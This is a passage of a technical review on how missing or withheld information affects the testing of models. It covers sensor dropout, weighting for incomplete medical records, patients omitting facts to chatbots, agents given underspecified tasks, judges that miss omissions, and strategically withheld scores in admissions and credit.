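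The evidence for such a sharp limit is thin because it comes from one model on one data set. Maestro had the second-largest loss on those data even at a rate of 20%, well within its training range, and on the intensive-care data it still ranked second at 50%. If each of the five wearable inputs drops out independently with a probability of 40%, three or more are missing in about 32% of training records, contrary to Zheng and colleagues' reasoning that Maestro never trained with more than two missing. The other models had trained at the same rate as the test, so only Maestro faced a shift. Training one model several times with different maximum rates would isolate the effect of that shift.

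Zhang and colleagues came closer to that experiment with their own detector, a modified BEVFusion-MIT. They varied the share of training examples that had no lidar data, then tested the detector with no lidar.

| Training examples without lidar | Score without lidar |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 22.1 |
| 25% | 32.8 |
| 40% | 31.5 |
| 50% | 32.0 |

A detector trained with lidar missing from a quarter of its examples did as well as any other when lidar was missing from every test case. The share of training examples with a gap therefore doesn't have to match the share of cases with that gap in use, as long as training includes enough examples of it. Maestro's 40% limit concerned how much was missing within a record, which may matter more.

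Training a model on one kind of missing data can also make it worse at handling another. When Zhang and colleagues trained the original BEVFusion-MIT with whole sensors missing, its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1. But its score fell from 41.2 to 18.1 with four laser beams, and from 66.9 to 56.1 on complete data. A benchmark that only switched off the lidar would have shown only the improvement. Their modified detector scored higher than the original on all of these tests and in every kind of weather.

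### Who goes without a test?

In medicine, a modality may be missing because a patient could not afford a specialized test or had limited access to it. *The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to study missing modalities, but its experiment removes each modality from each patient independently, with the same probability for everyone. In that experiment, both accuracy and fairness between groups declined as more modalities went missing.

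A test like this can show that a model relies on different inputs for different groups, but it cannot measure the effect of unequal access because it gives every group the same access. Suppose two groups are the same size, and in each the model is right for 90% of patients who have a scan and 70% of those who don't. If a tester removes 20% of scans at random, the model is right for 86% of each group. If instead 5% of one group and 35% of the other have no scan, 20% of patients still lack one overall, but the model is right for 89% of the first group and 83% of the second.

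### How much is a modality worth?

Developers also commonly remove modalities to decide which ones are worth collecting. For example, they might train one model with X-rays and another without, then compare the two on patients who have every modality. *ICYM2I* shows that this comparison can badly misstate the value of the X-rays, because patients who have every modality may differ from other patients.

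Its simplest simulation translates easily into a medical example. Of 1,000 patients, half are positive on a first test and half on a second, and the results are unrelated. A patient has the disease only if both are positive. Everyone takes the first test, but doctors order the second for 80% of patients with a positive first result and 20% of those with a negative one. (The paper gives these figures as the chances that the second input is missing, but its results fit the version used here.)

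| First result | Second result | Disease | All patients | Patients with both results | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes | 250 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Positive | Negative | No | 250 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Negative | Positive | No | 250 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Negative | Negative | No | 250 | 50 | 5 | 250 |

Across all patients, the two tests are equally useful. Each has an AUROC of 0.83 alone, and together they identify the disease perfectly. Among the 500 patients with both results, the first test has an AUROC of 0.67 and the second has 0.92. The first test looks weak in this group because doctors have already used it to select these patients. As a result, adding the second test to the first seems to raise AUROC by 0.33, twice the true gain of 0.17.

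The solution in *ICYM2I* is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each complete case the weight

w = 1 / P(M = 0 | C)

M = 0 means that every modality is present, and C stands for the observed facts that determine who gets tested, here the first result. A patient who had a 20% chance of getting the second test counts five times, to stand in for the four similar patients who did not get it. For a model whose error on case i is Lᵢ, the weighted average

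(1/n) × Σ wᵢLᵢ

taken over the complete cases, is an unbiased estimate of the average error across all n patients. The developer needs to use the weights in both training and testing. In the paper's simulation, neural networks scored 0.66 and 0.93 on the two inputs without weights, and 0.83 and 0.85 with them.

The weights make the estimate less precise because a few patients count for a lot. The standard formula for the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, the 500 complete cases give about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. Precision drops sharply when some patients have only a 1% chance of being tested, since each one who is tested then counts 100 times.

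Weighting also assumes that the missingness is MAR, so that C explains why modalities are missing, and that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record. If doctors never ordered the second test after a negative first result, no patients with a negative first result would have complete records, so there would be none to give more weight to. The method also fails if the chance that an input is missing depends on its own value. When *ICYM2I* simulated this, the second input scored 0.67 both with and without the weights, although its true score was 0.84.

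Its hospital study covers 98,397 adults who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound, only 12.8% of whom also had a chest X-ray. The task was to use the ECG and X-ray to detect structural heart disease, with the ultrasound diagnosis as the reference. After weighting, the AUROC was 0.82 for the ECG alone, 0.73 for the X-ray alone and 0.83 for both together, so the X-ray added almost nothing to the ECG.

The paper also splits the inputs' information about the disease into what only the ECG provides, what only the X-ray provides, what both provide and what emerges only from combining them. Weighting reduced the X-ray-only share from about 5% of the total to 1.8% because the estimate of the information both provide rose from 0.10 to 0.48 bits. The amount of X-ray-only information rounds to 0.01 bits with or without weighting.

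That rise is hard to believe for a model with an AUROC of 0.83. About 21% of the patients had the disease, so their diagnoses contain about 0.73 bits of uncertainty. By the weighted estimates, the two inputs together would resolve 0.57 bits, more than three quarters of the total. The AUROC figures are therefore better evidence than the 1.8%, but they still depend on the assumption that age, sex and the ECG explain who gets an X-ray. If doctors also order X-rays because of a cough or breathlessness, the weights may be wrong.

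### Hospital records with and without X-rays

Weighting estimates how useful X-rays would be if everyone had one. A hospital may also want to know how much they help when most patients have none. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, addressed that question with CareBench, a benchmark built from the MIMIC-IV hospital database and its chest X-rays. CareBench uses the gaps already in the data, where 7,149 of 26,947 intensive-care stays (26.5%) had a suitable X-ray.

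Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on the stays with X-rays, and then on all stays. The table compares the best model that used only the hospital records with the best that also used X-rays. The scores are AUPRC, which is higher when a model finds more of the patients with a condition while raising fewer false alarms.

| Task | Stays | Records only | Records and X-rays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
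| Identify 25 conditions | With X-rays | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.023 |
| Identify 25 conditions | All | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.009 |
| Predict death in hospital | With X-rays | 0.451 | 0.481 | 0.030 |
| Predict death in hospital | All | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.007 |

The gain from X-rays is much smaller across all stays. Yin and colleagues conclude that missing X-rays quickly erode the benefit unless a model's design allows for them. A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that an X-ray can only help with a patient who has one. If the gain stayed the same for the 26.5% of stays with X-rays and was zero for the rest, the overall gains would be about 0.006 and 0.008, close to the observed 0.009 and 0.007. This is only a rough check, because AUPRC is not a simple average over patients, and the two groups of stays differ in size and in how ill the patients were. Separate scores for stays with and without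 X-rays, from the models trained on all stays, would show whether those models make worse use of the X-rays they have.

Yin and colleagues also raised the share of missing X-rays from 0 to 80% in a controlled experiment. Two models designed to stop the richer hospital records from dominating training lost accuracy more slowly than two designed for missing modalities. A developer who chose a model because it was designed for missing inputs could therefore have chosen a less robust one.

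The natural gaps in CareBench are more realistic than random deletion. But as in the study by Liang and colleagues, some of them probably come from the limited coverage of the public X-ray collection rather than from medical decisions. The results for stays with X-rays may be more relevant to a hospital that X-rays most of its intensive-care patients.

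## What happens when users leave facts out of a prompt?

Unlike a table, a prompt has no empty fields to show what the user left out. To write down its mask, someone would first have to decide which facts the prompt should contain, and that depends on the answer to the prompt, which nobody knows yet. For example, if a patient is vomiting, it matters whether they have diabetes, while for a sore calf it matters whether they have just been on a long journey.

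Users don't leave facts out at random. They rarely list diseases they don't have, and they often fail to mention a disease they do have because they don't see its relevance. Whether a prompt mentions diabetes therefore depends on whether the user has it, so diabetes status is missing not at random (MNAR).

Omissions are also hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 adults who ask a chatbot about vomiting have diabetes, and 40 of those 100 mention it. Of the 960 users who don't mention diabetes, 60 (about 6%) have it. A model that assumes none of the 960 have diabetes would usually be right, but vomiting after a missed insulin dose can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent care.

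*MTDiag* (2026), a data set of diagnostic conversations, points out that a medical exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a patient may not know what is clinically relevant.

### People using a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

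Participants read a scenario, imagined it was happening to them, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

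| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot (the control group) had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who had one. The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

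A model's exam scores did not predict how well people did when using it. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from a standard medical benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### What participants left out

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine added nothing. Those nine make up 30% of the conversations read, but with so few conversations the true share could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%.

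Omission was only one of several causes. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could explain the symptoms. Two models focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The table above gives a rough idea of how much omission could explain. On average, the share of cases in which a model named a relevant condition was 26 percentage points lower when it talked to a participant than when it worked alone. Omitted facts probably account for part of that drop. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the model had already named the condition. Omission might still have contributed indirectly to this second drop, because a model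 with few facts has to offer more possibilities. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants were hardly any better at choosing among them, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of omission. Researchers could do so by adding the missing facts to the participants' messages, sending them to the same models again and measuring the improvement. Role-playing also makes it hard to know how much real patients would leave out. Unlike patients at home, the participants had every relevant fact in front of them in writing, but they also had less reason to be thorough than someone who is ill.

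The models did little to recover the missing facts. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the conversations using criteria designed for selecting medical students. They rarely saw a model ask targeted questions at the right time, as a good doctor would. These were the longest conversations from two scenarios, so they aren't typical, but a long conversation gives a model more chances to ask.

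### Do newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's authors argues that studies of newer systems for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

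The triage evidence is only partly relevant, because these studies usually give the model a finished case. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer ones. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this test made the model choose from fixed options and suppressed clarifying questions. That is a serious limitation here, because asking is the main way a model can recover a fact the user left out.

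Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, came closer to testing omission. They wrote four cases that open with a short, misspelled message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient who has been throwing up suggests food poisoning, and mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection only in the third message. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once with no instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

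Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, and with it, none did. But the instruction didn't make the models ask the right question. Hua and colleagues also ran the vomiting case with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the sore-calf case, the patient's long car ride came up in all six conversations.

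The models had the relevant medical knowledge. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all of them recognized the danger and recommended more urgent care. They also asked questions from the start when the opening message was "chest hurt". The risk was greatest when the opening message sounded harmless. Because the study had only four cases and one run for each combination, it can show that current models sometimes behave this way, but not how often.

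A larger study of real patients, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), recruited 802 US adults through Google's health app. Some prepared for a medical appointment with a chatbot that followed a structured workflow, and others used a chatbot that had minimal instructions but was built on the same model. Clinicians and patients both rated the structured version higher, which supports the idea that a model's instructions matter. But every participant used AI, so the study can't show whether AI left them better prepared than they would have been without it. None of these studies repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues with current models, so the size of the problem today is unknown.

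### Simulated users and real ones

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations, in which a model received the scenario and asked for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did.

The simulated and human users also struggled with different scenarios. If the simulation had predicted human results perfectly, human accuracy in a scenario would have risen by one percentage point for each extra point of simulated accuracy. For naming conditions, the actual slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

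In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison of 451 people playing the customer and 31 simulated customers, keeping the AI agent the same. They used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent changes flights or handles returns.

The simulated customers tended to give more details up front. A real customer might give only a first name and ask for help with a return, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date. To measure such differences, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a similarity score,

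similarity = 100 × 2 × min(S, H) / (S + H)

where S is the simulated customers' average on some measure and H is the real customers' average. For example, UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. That is a similarity of 70 out of 100.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers' extra detail may explain the gap, but they were also more polite and less likely to complain, and the study doesn't separate these effects. UserLM-8B lowered the agent's success rate despite giving so much detail, probably because it was bad at following the task's instructions. Chance also accounts for some of the differences. On tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with real people by about 10 percentage points on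 average, but rates also differed by about 8 points between separate groups of real people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

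Telling the simulator to act more like a person isn't a reliable solution either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote such an instruction, based on their own findings, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviour became more realistic, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Removing facts from an agent's task

Another approach is to start with a complete request and remove something important. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, did this for 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing reports. They tested five models, each with four harnesses, meaning the software that manages a model's tools and memory. Every task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing:

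- **Goal:** what the agent should produce. For example, the request names a file but not what to do with it.
- **Context:** what the agent needs to know to do the work. A request for a sales report no longer identifies the authoritative source of the data.
- **Constraint:** what the agent must not do. A scheduling request no longer prohibits access to certain material.

Three runs of each combination gave 20,160 runs in total. A run is complete if the agent finished the intended task, compliant if the agent broke none of the original rules, and successful if both are true. The last column is an estimate of what the success rate would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

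| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information given | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
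| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish the task. Without clear context, they also used about 60% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with complete information, perhaps because they had to search for the right source. Missing constraints are the most worrying because they are the hardest to notice. Without them, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete information, but every finished task broke a rule the user had not stated, so a test that measured only completion would have shown no harm.

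The agents in Huang and colleagues' test had a 0% success rate, but they could hardly follow rules they never received. They also had tools that could access protected information or exceed the task's limits. The result shows that the agents didn't work out the rules for themselves, but it doesn't measure how often real users forget to state a rule that matters.

Incomplete requests also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete information, but averaged 17.0% and 13.6% across the six incomplete versions, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A developer who chose Sol or Luna based on the complete tasks would have a success rate about 8 or 11 percentage points lower on the incomplete ones than with DeepSeek. These averages weight the six versions equally, but nobody knows how common each kind of gap is in real requests.

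Huang and colleagues knew the full task and removed one kind of important information at a time. Real users may leave out several facts at once and add a wrong explanation, like the patient who blames food poisoning. Deleting random sentences would be even less realistic, because most deletions from a long description would remove unimportant details.

Lay people omit important facts from legal documents, according to two studies cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). In a survey, US judges and court clerks named missing material facts as a recurring problem in documents from people without a lawyer. In an experiment, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the lay people were worse at reporting legally relevant details. Lou and Shin also tested language models on 100 exam questions, but they added typing errors and irrelevant sentences rather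 than removing facts, so their results don't show how much missing facts lower a model's accuracy.

### Asking, guessing or declining to answer

A model that lacks an important fact can ask for it, guess it or decline to give a definite answer. Asking is usually best if the user knows the fact, such as that they have diabetes.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would decline to answer questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or lacked necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often carry internal signs that a problem has no solution but still don't decline to answer.

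More recent results concern asking. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the harness made a large difference to how often agents asked for information. Agents using a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. Nobody answered these questions during the runs. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers took every run with a question and replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness with complete information:

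estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with complete information. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer to any question supplies all the missing information. Even so, success with missing constraints rises only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents rarely asked about missing rules, presumably because the request gave no sign of them.

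In medical interviews, as in the vomiting case, a model can ask plenty of questions and still miss the one that matters. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tests models on simulated patients based on hospital records, and the information they most often missed was the patient's medical history. DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about it in 95% of interviews, and even HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, failed to in 62%.

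Models fill some gaps in a prompt better than others. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 60 requirements that developers leave out of their instructions, such as starting with a summary or warning travellers about the weather. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Lou and Shin cite 41.1% as the share of cases in which models silently make up values for omitted facts and answer anyway. Their citation presents a success rate as a failure rate and applies it to omitted facts, which Yang and colleagues didn't study.

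The difference matters because a model can often guess what most developers want. The models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format to the same standard, but 22.9% of those that apply only in certain situations. A model can infer from convention that a summary is probably welcome, but not whether a particular user takes insulin.

### Scoring answers when something is missing

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to score another model's answers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that such judges are bad at noticing omissions. They took clinical notes summarizing consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or changing one fact. Then they measured how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy lower than the original, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

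Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or changed facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When given one note at a time, as they would be in practice, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because an omission leaves no text for a judge to check.

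Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The method that found the most omissions flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 30% of notes had an omission, this method would flag about 15% of all notes (0.30 × 36.9% + 0.70 × 6.2%), half the true rate. A tester who knew both error rates could correct the total, but Fox and colleagues found that thresholds set on their benchmark didn't carry over to notes from commercial products.

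The study concerns facts missing from a summary, not from a user's prompt, but a tester checking whether a chatbot failed to ask about diabetes is also looking for an omission. Unlike Fox and colleagues' judges, the tester knows which facts they removed, so they can check whether the chatbot asked about diabetes instead of asking a judge whether the conversation was thorough. This check covers only the facts on the tester's list, so a person still needs to read some conversations to find important questions the list left out.

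## How should a test treat information withheld on purpose?

Some people hide information because they gain from its absence, unlike chatbot users who forget to mention their diabetes. A spammer drops the words that a filter looks for, a loan applicant leaves out an account with missed payments, and a company that supplies data for a study holds back values that would make its product look bad.

Each case needs a different test. The spammer wants the filter to make a mistake, so the tester has to look for the most harmful deletions. The loan applicant only wants the loan, so the tester has to work out which facts each applicant would hide. The company acts before anyone trains the model, so the tester has to examine what the model learned from the remaining data. In all three cases, the missingness mechanism depends on the model or on how its developer handles missing data, and it can change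 whenever the developer changes either.

### An opponent who deletes inputs

Suppose a spam filter adds up points for four inputs, worth 3, 1, 1 and 1, and blocks any message that scores more than 2.5. A message with all four scores 6. Of the six ways to delete two inputs, three remove the 3-point input and leave 2 points, so the message gets through. The other three leave 4 points, so the filter still blocks it. If a test deleted two inputs at random, the filter would fail half the time. An opponent who knows the points would delete the 3-point input and any other, and succeed every time.

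If each input were worth 1.5 points instead, the message would still score 6, and deleting any two inputs would leave 3, so the filter would never fail.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) built a training method on this idea in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They describe a game in which a developer chooses a classifier's weights and an opponent then deletes up to K inputs from each case. The developer looks for the weights that minimize the maximum loss these deletions can cause, an approach called minimax.

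For a case with inputs xⱼ, weights wⱼ and true class y (+1 or −1), each input contributes y × wⱼ × xⱼ towards the right answer. Let m be the sum of these contributions. A standard classifier called a support vector machine pays a penalty of max(0, 1 − m) for the case. The opponent removes the K largest contributions. If they add up to s, the penalty becomes

max(0, 1 − m + s)

Training minimizes the sum of these penalties plus a term that discourages large weights. Because the opponent always deletes the inputs that contribute most, the best defence is usually to avoid relying on a few inputs. Globerson and Roweis showed that a computer can find the optimal weights efficiently, even though the opponent may delete different inputs from every case.

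They also considered an opponent who must delete the same inputs from every case, which is closer to what a broken sensor does. This opponent is weaker, but the problem is harder to solve because the developer may have to check every combination of deleted inputs. One of their spam data sets has 57 inputs, and there are about 43 billion ways to remove ten of them.

In tests on handwritten digits, with only 50 training images of each digit, the new method lost less accuracy than a support vector machine as more pixels were deleted. On the spam data, which has 57 inputs, it did better even when nothing was missing. But the digit experiment deleted pixels at random, so it shows that preparing for deliberate deletion can help with random deletion, and doesn't measure how well the method withstands an opponent who chooses what to delete.

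### Applicants who hide low scores

A person who withholds facts to get a better decision is easier to predict than an opponent, because they hide only what hurts them. Suppose a college's applicants have exam scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the college fills in the average, 50, when an applicant doesn't report a score. Only applicants who scored below 50 gain by withholding, so half the scores go missing. The missing scores average 25, so the college overestimates them by 25 points on average.

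If a tester deletes half the scores at random, the missing ones average 50 and the average error is zero. Two other common measures are the same whether scores are deleted at random or withheld on purpose. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, is 25 points, and the average squared error is about 833. But if the college admits everyone with an estimated score of at least 40, it admits every applicant whose true score is below 40 when scores are withheld, and only half of them when scores are deleted at random.

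The college may later learn the true scores of the people who withheld them, and start filling in 25 for missing scores. Applicants between 25 and 50 now report their scores, and the scores still missing average 12.5. If the college then fills in 12.5, that average falls to 6.25, and so on. The share of scores missing also halves each time. A tester who copied the gaps from last year's applications would be testing the new rule on applicants' responses to the old one.

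Economists call this process unravelling. In theory, it ends with almost everyone reporting. It stops earlier if some people have an innocent reason for a gap. Suppose a fifth of the applicants could not take the exam, and would have had the same spread of scores as everyone else. The college can't tell them apart from those who hide a score, so it fills in the average for both groups. The cut-off t below which people withhold then settles where

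t = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (t/100) × (t/2)) / (0.2 + 0.8 × t/100)

which gives t ≈ 31. The average error is zero again, just as under random deletion, but it conceals two opposite errors. The college underestimates the applicants who could not take the exam by about 19 points on average, and overestimates those who hid a score by about 15.

In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) analyse a rule they call "no adverse inference", under which a college fills in each missing score with the one it would expect from the rest of that application and concludes nothing from the fact that the score is missing. Many colleges promise something similar. Ordinary imputation also does this when it predicts a missing value from the other inputs, which gives anyone who scored below their prediction a reason to withhold their score.

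The cut-off for what people report changes if the receiver handles a gap in another way. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyses a receiver who gives the filled-in value only a fraction λ of the weight of a reported one. It finds that people report whatever beats the filled-in value when λ is close to 1, and whatever beats the receiver's overall estimate when λ is 0, which means the receiver ignores the gap.

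### What real applicants do

College admissions offer unusually good evidence because researchers can sometimes see the scores that applicants withheld. In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) studied 275,920 people who had taken the SAT, a US admissions exam, and applied to at least one of 50 colleges that had made it optional. Only 44% of the applications included a score. Applicants whose scores were lowest relative to a college's own students reported them less than half the time, while those at or above the 80th percentile did so about 90% of the time.

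Applicants also seemed to consider what score a college would assume if they didn't report one. Among those with a score at the 25th percentile, students with grades around B reported it about 75% of the time, and students with A or A+ grades about 35% of the time. A student with top grades can expect the college to assume a higher score. A realistic simulation therefore can't use the same cut-off for withholding every applicant's score.

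Whether a score was missing also depended on the college. About a quarter of those who applied to several of the colleges reported their score to some and withheld it from others. Colleges whose websites stressed the importance of scores received more of them. Applicants with low scores were also more likely to withhold them if the pandemic had closed many test centres nearby, as unravelling theory predicts. In the example above, raising the share of innocent gaps from 10% to 20% raises the cut-off from 24 to 31.

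At the University of Texas at Austin, a withheld test score was informative even when the rest of the application was known (UT Austin, 2024). Applicants asked the university to consider their scores in 42% of nearly 73,000 applications, although an estimated 90% or more had taken an exam. The median SAT score was 1420 for those who asked and 1160 for those who did not. Among students who enrolled in 2023, those who had asked earned first-semester grades 0.86 points higher on average, after adjustment for school grades, class rank and other factors.

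Full unravelling did not happen in these admissions rounds, partly because colleges had promised not to penalize missing scores and many seem to have kept that promise. At 56% of the colleges that McManus and colleagues studied, applicants whose scores were in the lowest quarter had an admission rate at least 3 percentage points higher if they withheld them. That comparison doesn't adjust for grades or anything else in the application.

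People also misjudge what to hide. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds reported their scores too rarely, although reporting raised their chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants learned only imperfectly how a school interpreted missing scores. Recipients make mistakes too. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many were too trusting when someone withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback.

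A tester should simulate both perfect withholding and, where field data exist, the way people actually withhold information. Perfect withholding isn't always the harder test for a model. When a strong applicant mistakenly hides a good score, the model may wrongly reject them.

### Removing the reason to withhold

A developer can also change the model so that hiding something never helps. This is easy if every honest record is complete, because the model can reject any incomplete record. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the harder case, in which some honest records have gaps too. They assumed that applicants can omit any of their inputs but can't change them.

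A classifier is called truthful if removing inputs from a record can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a college accepts either of two exams. If it admits applicants who report only a high score on the second exam, it must also admit applicants who report the same score along with a low score on the first. Otherwise, those applicants would leave out the low score.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three ways to build such classifiers:

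- **Minimum cut:** if the developer knows how common each type of record is, an algorithm finds the truthful set of decisions with the fewest errors.
- **Hill climbing:** several models each use a fixed set of inputs and reject anyone who lacks one of them. The system accepts an applicant if any of the models does.
- **Restricted logistic regression:** every input is coded as zero or more, no weight may be negative, and a missing input counts as zero. Leaving one out can then only lower the applicant's score or keep it the same.

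The researchers tested these methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. They removed 20% of the values at random to represent unintentional gaps. Then they compared honest applicants with applicants who knew the classifier and withheld values when doing so helped them. The table shows accuracy with four inputs, after the researchers sorted continuous values into bins.

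| Data | Separate models, honest | Separate models, withholding | Imputation, honest | Imputation, withholding | Restricted regression, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 79.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Germany | 63.3% | 51.6% | 65.2% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Poland | 70.8% | 52.2% | 71.9% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Taiwan | 68.4% | 58.7% | 68.6% | 54.1% | 64.6% |

Using a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs does badly when applicants withhold information on purpose, because an applicant with four inputs can choose among 16 patterns and needs only one that leads to acceptance.

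A developer who tested these three methods on honest applicants would choose imputation for the German, Polish and Taiwanese data. If applicants then started to withhold information, imputation would be 7 to 11 percentage points less accurate than restricted regression. The risk was greater with all the inputs. On the Polish data, imputation's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 50.3%, while restricted regression's stayed at 77.3%.

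A classifier can be truthful but useless, for example if it rejects everybody. On the Taiwanese data, restricted regression was no better than guessing until the researchers sorted the inputs into bins, because without bins it can't use an input that counts against an applicant. The minimum-cut method was close to guessing on all four data sets when it had to use every input.

The method also disadvantages people with innocent gaps. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give the example of immigrants without a credit history, and say some disadvantage is inevitable, because if a blank record were enough for acceptance, everyone would submit one. Their experiment doesn't show how large this effect is, since its innocent gaps were random and no more common in one group than another.

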